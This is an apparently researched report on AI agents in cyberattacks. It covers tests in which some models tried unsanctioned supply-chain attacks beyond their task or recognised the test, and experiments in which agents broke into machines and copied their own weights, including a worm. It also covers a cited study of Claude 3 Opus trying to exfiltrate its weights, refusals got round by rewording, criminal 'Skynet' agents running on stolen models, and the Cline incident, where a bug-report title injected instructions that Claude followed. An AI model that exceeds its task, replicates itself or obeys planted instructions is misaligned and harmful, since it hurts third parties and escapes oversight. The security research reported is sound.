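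| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
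| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it had trouble with steps such as registering an account. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it can process.

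These percentages don't measure how often the models would attack outsiders in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the classifiers and the exercises required hacking from the start. Each agent also began with a summary saying that the obvious approaches had already failed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's earlier report on OpenAI's newest model in this group, adds that the missing safeguards would probably have blocked much of what that model did. The tests are better evidence that an attack like the one in July was not a freak event, and that some models are far more likely than others to go beyond their task under identical conditions.

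The comparison between models also has a weakness, because they differed in how often they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its command results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the others. If Astra attacked because it thought that nobody could be hurt, its 32 per cent figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Its instructions still prohibited attacking those targets, whether or not they were real.

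The low rates of the newer Anthropic models may understate how often they would attack outside a test. These models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model may hold back because it regards the attack as wrong or because it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so they don't claim that the newer models are safer.

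In AISI's exercises, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, which developed both models, got the opposite ranking in an evaluation it built after the Hugging Face attack and reported when it launched Astra in September. The models faced difficult or impossible tasks without the usual safeguards. Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

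Both results may be accurate, because the exercises were different and OpenAI counted any step beyond the permitted targets, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. OpenAI also designed its evaluation around a failure it already knew about and had a strong incentive to correct. Astra may have learned to avoid that particular failure without becoming more careful overall, or it may have recognised the evaluation. A third party could help settle this by running both models on both sets of exercises and counting the same actions in each.

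## Experiments in which agents copy themselves onto other machines

No account of the July incidents describes an agent installing its own model on a machine it had broken into. In 2026, three research groups tested whether agents can do this by telling them to spread. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published its experiment in May, followed by researchers in Toronto and Cambridge in June and Anthropic in October.

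### Why a copy is a hijacked machine

To copy itself, an agent has to move its harness, instructions and model to another machine and start the model there. The model is by far the largest part because it consists of billions of parameters, also called weights. The running copy uses that machine's processors, memory and electricity, and whoever owns or rents the machine pays for them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade, 2026) puts the rental price of the two GPUs its largest model needs at $5 to $8 per hour. It also cites the security company Mandiant's figure of a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that ran for 10 days would use $1,200 to $1,920 worth of computing.

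Unlike a cryptomining program, a copied agent can use the stolen computing power to break into more machines. A program that spreads like this is called a worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the worm's model runs on its victims' hardware, each new victim costs the attacker nothing extra. If the attacker rented GPUs instead, the bill would grow with every copy.

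### What the Palisade agents had to do

In the main experiment, Air and colleagues ran two containers on a GPU server, connected by an isolated network. One held the agent, and the other ran a website with a deliberate, easily exploited flaw. Across the experiments, the flaws came from four common classes. The websites had none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each stored a login for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do.

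The instructions named the target and told the agent to break in, find the login and install a copy of itself. The agent had to find the security flaw on its own and work out how to transfer the model and start it. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success if the copy answered a query.

They tested four of Alibaba's Qwen models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Agents based on these models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run only on servers their developers control, so agents based on them installed the largest Qwen model instead.

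| Model directing the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
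| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for a test of ability. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that describing the task's purpose differently could get around a refusal. Anyone with an open-weight model can also remove its safety training.

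Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33 per cent of runs without a refusal, and the paper says Qwen "already matches" GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had the harder task, because it had to move a much larger model and did everything in one session, while the Qwen agent handed the copying to a second agent that started with an empty context. The samples are also small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen and 20 to 50 per cent for GPT-5.4.

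### Where attempts failed

The Claude models had less trouble breaking into the target than getting a copy to work there. Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained administrator rights in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and got a copy working in 2. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs and started the software that runs the model in 26, but only 6 copies answered a query. Better system administration, rather than better hacking, therefore accounts for most of the rise in the success rate to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6.

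The Qwen models failed more often at the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained administrator rights in 30 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse. In half of those, it never started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Whenever it transferred the weights, it got the copy working. Qwen3.6-27B had trouble at a later stage, and 11 of the 27 models it transferred never started.

Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to full context windows and transfers that timed out "rather than capability limits". This distinction is generous, because an agent that runs out of context halfway through a job has still failed to do it. But their explanation suggests that success rates would be higher with a harness built for the purpose than with the general-purpose ones they used.

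### Copies that make further copies

To test whether a copy could copy itself again, the researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and started new rounds from them. The success rate was 9 per cent in the second round and 6 per cent in the third, again without refusals.

Each round began from a saved success, so a failure never ended the chain. Multiplying the success rates for the three rounds gives a chance of about 1 in 930 that three single attempts in a row would all succeed. A real copy could keep trying, so its chance of eventually completing the chain would be higher. But copies can also refuse, and the model did so in none of 114 runs in the second round and in 327 of 421 in the third, although its weights were the same.

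Air and colleagues also tested an unbroken chain of copies, using Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India. They gave the agent on the first machine a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still able to continue.

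The copies didn't have to search for targets, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one. The paper describes one such chain, which shows that this can happen, but not how often. In a separate test in containers, the agent also had to launch its successor's attack, and 3 of 48 runs with two other Qwen models succeeded.

Palisade's public simulator extends the results to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it projects 13,000 copies of Opus within twelve hours, which means the number doubles about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, but even so, the projection seems to assume that someone has stolen Opus's weights. In the experiment Opus installed Qwen, so the next break-in would have fallen to Qwen, which had a lower success rate.

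### Size, memory and transfer time

The agents moved a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that was about 119 GB, roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters. The model uses only about 10 billion parameters at a time, but the machine has to hold all of them. Air and colleagues ran it on two H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, which leaves about 40 GB for everything else, including the text the model is working on.

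Transferring 119 GB takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. The whole copying process took the agents 30 to 60 minutes because they also had to install software and start the model.

Only the 119 GB figure in the table below is a published size. The figure for Qwen3.6-27B assumes two bytes per parameter. The closed model is hypothetical, with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each. Some of the largest models are thought to have more parameters than that, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

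| Model | Weights | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold them | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | about 54 GB | 1 | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | about 119 GB | 2 | 16 minutes |
| Hypothetical closed model | about 5,000 GB | 63 | 11 hours |

An agent based on an open-weight model already has access to the model's weights or can download them. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested it. A ban on outbound internet access would block this route but not a direct transfer between two machines on the same network.

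An agent based on a closed model can copy its harness, but to copy and run the model it would have to steal the weights from the developer and find dozens of connected GPUs. Otherwise, every copy of the harness would need a working key to query the developer's servers, someone would have to pay for the queries, and the developer could stop the copies by revoking the key. Revoking a key would not stop an open-weight model running on hijacked hardware, because it doesn't need the developer's servers.

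### Spreading to smaller machines

Few machines on the internet have GPUs this large. To work around this, Guan and colleagues used a model small enough for a single GPU and ran it only on the hijacked machines that had one. Smaller devices received the rest of the worm and sent their queries to those machines.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and household devices with common weaknesses. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws published after its model's training data ended, using public security notices it read during the attack.

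Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the worm's success rates at about 80 per cent for finding a weakness, 53 per cent for exploiting it and 88 per cent for copying itself, or 37 per cent for all three. The copying rate is much higher than in most of Palisade's tests, but the researchers behind the worm had given it ready-made tools for that stage. The worm reached more of the network than the 37 per cent rate would suggest, probably because it made repeated attempts over a week.

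Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested cheap consumer hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which had 4 GB of memory each and cost about $55 apiece, or $825 in total. The model worked, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, so an attack that needed 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

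In a separate test, a worm had to spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyse its July logs, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what the headline claimed. Strictly speaking, he is right. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the machines had an entrance that required no login, and that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The copies could not have continued without that server. Zhou and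 Freeman state these limits and call the result an upper bound. Their forecast also has this weakness, because a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on this test would still not have shown that it could get into a locked device.

### AISI's tests of the component skills

UK AISI began measuring such abilities before anyone had tested the full chain. Success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

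Earlier in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at UK AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test separate skills involved in self-replication. The tasks involve obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine and keeping it running there. Where possible, they use simulated payment services and cloud providers. According to AISI, a model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to replicate.

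If an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI's 60 per cent and Palisade's 81 per cent are therefore not directly comparable. Palisade tested the whole sequence, but its targets were very easy and its agents did not have to obtain money or stay hidden.

The two sets of results agree on where models were weak in 2025. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access. Opus 4 had the same difficulty in Palisade's experiment, where it always got in but rarely managed the transfer. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome this difficulty, at least on undefended machines.

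Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's assessment that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". That assessment predates Opus 4.6 and all three 2026 experiments. A later update, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, covers only hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. This progress makes the Palisade experiment's use of weak targets a less reassuring limitation than it was in May, but it is not direct evidence about whether a copy could survive.

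### Defended machines, discovery and inclination

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks reproduced in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked normal defences, but reply that other research is already improving agents' hacking ability and that their own contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. That is a fair description of the paper, but the success rates still can't be applied to real networks because the targets lacked those defences.

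Air and colleagues consider the search for suitable victims a bigger obstacle. An agent would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with large enough GPUs, and the experiment skipped this step. The researchers expect the search to become easier as capable models get smaller and more companies install GPUs. Guan and colleagues' worm partly supports this expectation, since only some of its victims needed a GPU.

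O'Reilly also argues that sending 100 GB through a company network after every break-in would expose the intruder. Air and colleagues answer that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that their agents used several transfer methods, which makes detection harder. O'Reilly's point is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for a cluster of GPU servers, where the large models would have to run anyway.

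None of the three experiments shows how long a copy would survive once defenders noticed it. Palisade ended its chain after three copies, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. The best real comparison is Hugging Face, which shut out OpenAI's agents about two days after they first ran commands on its machines. An agent copying itself at Palisade's pace of less than an hour per copy could spread widely in two days if there were enough vulnerable GPU servers.

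The experiments also can't show whether an agent would copy itself without being asked. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights to an outside server in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. Such results show that particular circumstances can trigger an attempt, but not how often attempts would occur in ordinary use.

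A criminal can order an agent to spread even if the agent has no inclination to do so. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks the more realistic concern for now is criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Palisade's design, in which a person gives the order and the agent does the rest, fits that threat much better than the threat of an agent acting on its own.

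## The criminal agent that runs on stolen AI models

In the summer of 2026, an attack agent contacted what looked like an unprotected AI model on the internet and instructed it to run a hacking campaign. The model was a honeypot, a decoy that the security company Symantec used to attract and record attacks. The agent's operators had designed it to run on models that other people had left open, and to use them to break into more machines and mine cryptocurrency there. Symantec published the case on 21 October. Nobody has shown that the agent succeeded against a real target.

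### What the decoy received

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* details the findings of Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar. The operators sent the honeypot their complete working prompt, which they could hardly avoid because every harness has to send its model the instructions and the list of tools. Whoever runs a hijacked model can therefore see what the agent using it is meant to do.

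The prompt instructed the model to scan the internet for targets, break into them through flaws in common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install mining programs. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The request included about 74 tool definitions, some for controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). It also contained text meant to keep the model from refusing.

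According to Infosecurity Magazine, the stolen model would have planned the attack, while the operators' own software carried out the scanning, break-ins and mining. Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* points out that this creates two groups of victims. The model's owner pays for the planning, and the owners of the attacked servers lose credentials and processor time.

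### How little the capture proves

The honeypot recorded the request but ran none of the tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted to do but not whether they ever did it. A tool definition only describes a tool to the model, so the 74 definitions don't prove that 74 working programs existed. The honeypot also couldn't show whether a real model would have followed the instructions.

The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions, not the number the agent took, and an operator can raise that limit by typing a larger number. At ten seconds per step, a full run would take more than eleven days, and the agent would need a working stolen model throughout. Symantec found tools for locating more leaked keys and open servers, which it took as a sign that the operators wanted the agent to sustain itself.

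TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* goes further and reports that the criminals "were also able to steal sensitive data". It also notes that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers there were or how many victims the agent compromised. In reporting the theft, the article seems to present one of the prompt's instructions as something that happened.

Symantec's largest figure is the more than 127,000 outside requests that the honeypot logged from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find model servers, try stolen keys or find exposed configuration files. This is good evidence that many people or programs hunt for open AI services, but it has little to do with this agent and doesn't show how widely it was used.

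The best evidence of actual mining is a second request, which reached the honeypot a day later from a different address. It contained a disguised script to install XMRig, an open-source program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Help Net Security calls the address "rotated", which implies that the same operators switched addresses. The script would fit the agent's instructions to install miners.

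But the link is an inference. If the honeypot ran for four months, it received about a thousand requests a day, so the timing alone is weak evidence. The script also seems to have been written for servers that stream video from cameras, and the published descriptions of the agent's targets don't mention such servers. Unrelated criminals also send miners to open model servers. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a miner that reached the company's own AI honeypot, with no sign that a language model planned the attack.

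Symantec sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about attacks like this. That is a reason to be careful with its claim that the case "marks a shift". Its report that it received the prompt is more credible, because other companies' decoys have caught similar agents.

### Similar agents on other decoys

Between March and May 2026, three separate operators used decoy servers as the models behind their attack tools, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*. Two ran frameworks for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The third used OpenAI's Codex to help analyse how websites work. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* adds that one operator aimed an agent at a real French shopping website and told it to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

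Symantec's agent wasn't the first of its kind. On 12 June, Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew for *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that somebody was testing the tool but that Sysdig hadn't seen it used against a third party.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a case from Google in which an intruder used stolen cloud access to run AI agents and services. The intruder also installed a hidden program that used a language model to work out how to carry out its instructions, then executed commands on the host machine. This is stronger evidence than the decoy cases that criminals run agents at their victims' expense, because the intruder had entered a real organisation's systems.

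### Who pays for the planning

Victims of LLMjacking who host their own models, on machines they own or rent, lose processor time and electricity, while victims with commercial accounts are billed for each token. The operator pays for none of this and, according to Symantec, also stays anonymous and avoids the bans AI companies impose for abuse.

Using stolen models gives the operators only partial anonymity. An AI company that examines the queries sees the victim's account instead of the operators' own, but the scans and break-ins still come from wherever the operators run their tools. Avoiding bans may matter more to them than anonymity. Anthropic's study of banned accounts shows that AI companies look for malicious users, whereas queries to a self-hosted model may go unmonitored.

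A rough calculation shows why an agent that installs miners needs a free model. The 15 queries that Opus 5 sent outside its RSIGym budget cost $0.004 each on average. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 per call. At these prices, 100,000 steps with one call per step would cost between $400 and $200,000.

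The Smominru mining network had earned about seven dollars per hijacked machine by 2018. At that rate, an operator who paid for the planning would need to infect about 57 machines to recover the lower bill and more than 28,000 to recover the higher one. Mining income has surely changed since then, and the agent was also meant to steal credentials that its operators could sell. Still, mining alone might not pay for an expensive model, an expense the operators avoid by using a stolen one.

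Some intruders steal the hardware and run their own model on it. In LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, Google's chief threat analyst John Hultquist says that criminal and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group in one case, have installed models on companies' hacked cloud servers. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another intrusion, in which the attacker requested a larger GPU allowance in the victim's name and kept several large machines running at the victim's expense. The copies in Palisade's experiment would use stolen hardware in the same way, but neither account describes an agent setting up the machines by itself.

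### Why one scanner finds many kinds of server

Most AI tools accept requests in the format OpenAI uses for its own models. A scanner can therefore send one standard query to many addresses and recognise the answers, whatever software is running there. It may find a model on a company's own server, a forgotten test system, or a gateway that passes requests on to the company's paid AI accounts. The gateway may be the most valuable find because it can give access to several commercial models at once.

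The criminal agent Symantec described also looked for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. An attacker who breaks into one may gain access to a company's files or databases as well as its AI models.

TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports on scanners that probed decoys run by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. The scanners tried OpenAI's and Google's request formats. To find out which model was answering, they asked questions too ordinary to set off an alarm, such as how many states the US has.

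The common format also makes it easy to build decoys. Kaspersky describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, imitated a powerful AI server running five different programs. An operator who picks servers automatically may well send an agent's full instructions to such a decoy.

Many servers are open because nobody set a password. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) cites Zenity's finding that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, doesn't require a password on its usual connection. LiteLLM, a gateway program, requires one only if an administrator turns this on. But Ollama isn't reachable from the internet by default, so somebody has to make it reachable and then leave it unprotected, which no software update can fix.

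### From stolen logins to a resale market

Sysdig says it coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. In the case it described, attackers entered a system through an old flaw in web software, stole cloud credentials and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* reports that they had a program to check whether credentials worked with ten AI services. The program sent just enough data to show what each credential allowed. Sysdig calculated that such theft could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

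At first, the thieves mostly wanted free access for themselves, but by the winter of 2025–26 some were selling it. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation Pillar Security discovered that searched for open AI servers, tested them and resold the access. Its marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price.

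Later prices suggest growing demand. ITmedia reports Google's finding that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. More buyers and sellers were also coming to the forums. Stolen access could still be far cheaper than a legitimate subscription. Google found discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua, which would bring a $200 monthly subscription down to $6. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the AI company blocked the account.

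By November, Google's incident responders had seen victims lose more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. These were actual charges, unlike Sysdig's 2024 figure. One resale service sold unlimited access for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google concluded that the service could make money only by using stolen keys. The service's outages probably happened when victims noticed the theft and revoked their keys.

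Large bills are a weakness of LLMjacking because they attract attention. Mining software can stay hidden for longer, and the miner Akamai found used only half the processor to avoid notice. Google nevertheless expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. This seems plausible for stolen cloud accounts, where a thief can run up a large bill within hours. A small self-hosted model has no such account to exploit, and its owner's processor may be worth more to a criminal for mining than for running the model.

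### What the counts measure

Several companies have tried to measure the number of open model servers or the attacks on them:

| Who counted | Period | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentinelLabs and Censys | Early 2026 | 175,000 Ollama servers reachable in 130 countries | Doesn't show how many anyone hijacked |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 attack sessions | Two addresses sent tens of thousands of probes |
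| Pillar Security | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 attack sessions | Counts sessions, not attackers or thefts |
| Symantec | Summer to October 2026 | More than 127,000 requests | Most requests were probes |

Infobae reported the first two results and Techzine the third. The rows can't be added together or read as a trend, because the companies counted different things and the same scanners may have visited several decoys.

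The count of reachable servers is the most useful one for estimating how many models an attack agent could find. About half of these servers, roughly 87,000, could carry out automated actions as well as generate text. Many of them may run models too weak to plan an attack, since even the best single-GPU model in Palisade's tests usually failed against easy targets.

### What autonomy adds to mining malware

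Symantec acknowledges that none of the agent's individual techniques was new. It thought the agent stood out because the operators had combined those techniques in a system that could direct itself, so that someone with less skill could run a broad campaign. Security researchers have also found conventional malware that does much of this without a language model.

QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet that scans for targets, breaks into them and spreads without human involvement. Ordinary scripts select which parts of the internet to scan again, and one of them helps the botnet avoid known honeypots. The agent Symantec described had far more elaborate instructions, but it sent those instructions to a honeypot.

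Conventional malware also has confirmed victims. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that installed miners on machines that mostly seemed to run outdated AI software, then used those machines to find and attack others. Infected machines used the poem only to work out which server to contact for instructions. For owners of exposed AI servers, this kind of malware is currently the better-documented danger.

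A language model may add little to an attack that only involves mining. Installing the same program on thousands of similar machines is repetitive, so a script does it faster and more cheaply. A script also keeps working when the owner of a stolen model closes the connection. A model could be much more useful when each target is different, such as when an intruder has to recognise a valuable credential in an unfamiliar database or find another route after security software blocks the first.

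Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* provides some evidence for this. In September 2026, attackers targeting a retail company typed commands by hand and kept trying to run a program that security software had blocked. The next day they began to use long, error-free scripts, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within about ten minutes of first examining the company's monitoring software, they used a component of that software to reach a second server.

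The pauses between commands suggest that a person was copying results into an AI tool and pasting its answers back, rather than running an autonomous agent. This is only one case, and the attackers may have had other help overnight. But it suggests that much of the benefit to attackers comes from the model's ability to solve problems, which they can use without letting it control the attack. Autonomy would mainly save the operator's time and allow more attacks to run at once.

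*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), a honeypot experiment, recorded about 8.1 million hacking attempts in three months and identified only eight possible AI agents. But *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports real campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. Those agents also used standard tools, which supports Symantec's point that the techniques are familiar.

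## Deployed assistants made to work or spend for outsiders

In February 2026, somebody used a leaked credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent, that installed a second agent on users' machines. The leak probably began when a bug report misled a third agent, which Cline's developers had set up to sort such reports. This sorting agent was legitimate and had only the permissions its owners had given it, unlike the agent caught by Symantec's honeypot, which criminals had built for themselves.

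### From a bug report to the release credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to their GitHub repository that started Anthropic's Claude for each new bug report. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could trigger the job by reporting a bug and that Claude could run shell commands in it.

The job copied the title of each report into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could use the title to instruct the agent to install a certain software package before doing anything else. Installing a package can run whatever code its author has attached. The security researcher Adnan Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository. He reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. Claude couldn't have inspected the attached code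 first, because the installation ran it automatically.

The developers had allowed the job to read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. Stealing that key would have allowed LLMjacking, but a more serious attack was possible through a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs can reuse them. The bug-report job shared its cache with a nightly job that released a test version of Cline and held the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker who controlled the bug-report job could replace the cached files with altered ones, and the nightly job would load them.

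Those credentials also worked for normal releases. Npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, ties such credentials to a package, and Cline used the same package for its test and normal releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. While replacing the credentials, the team deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but the page didn't display the exposed one.

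The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and an editor extension marketplace. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old credentials. Six days after that reply, somebody used the npm credential that still worked to publish Cline 2.3.0.

### About 4,000 downloads

The new version contained the same program as the previous one, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It affected only Cline's command-line edition, not its extensions for code editors. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

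The security company StepSecurity had flagged the release within 14 minutes because it came from a user account instead of Cline's automated release system and lacked the usual proof of origin. According to StepSecurity's report, Likhith (2026), *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, the release was downloaded approximately 4,000 times. Neither Cline nor Khan states how many times it was installed.

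Downloads are a poor substitute for that count because automated build systems and security scanners also download packages, and one machine may do so repeatedly. Cline's package normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That is about 4,300 in eight hours, so the 4,000 downloads are roughly what ordinary traffic would produce.

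The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. In the same article, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low because the added instruction installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because that service keeps running after a restart and can execute commands and read credentials. This is fair when OpenClaw is running, but most of the danger depends on somebody starting it. Cline found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

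### Which links are proven

The cybersecurity researcher Michael Bargury searched an archive of public GitHub activity for traces of the attack. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) describes a report that an unknown account opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January, with an instruction planted in its title. About five minutes later, the account closed the report and changed the title to "user error". Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker got the idea from it.

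Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern as typical of a tool he had published to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache.

| Link in the chain | Best evidence | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bug report could make the agent run a stranger's code | Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline's confirmation | Proven |
| Somebody tried this on the real repository | The archived report of 28 January | Proven |
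| The attempt worked and altered the cache | The failed release jobs | Likely |
| The altered cache exposed the publishing credentials | The same failures, and the anonymous email | Likely |
| An exposed npm credential published version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Well supported, though only Cline has the records |
| One person was behind all of it | The order of events | Unknown |

Cline's post-mortem says only that an attacker could have carried out the theft, and Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. The Hacker News is less careful and presents the whole chain as "exactly what happened", though it acknowledges that nobody knows who was responsible.

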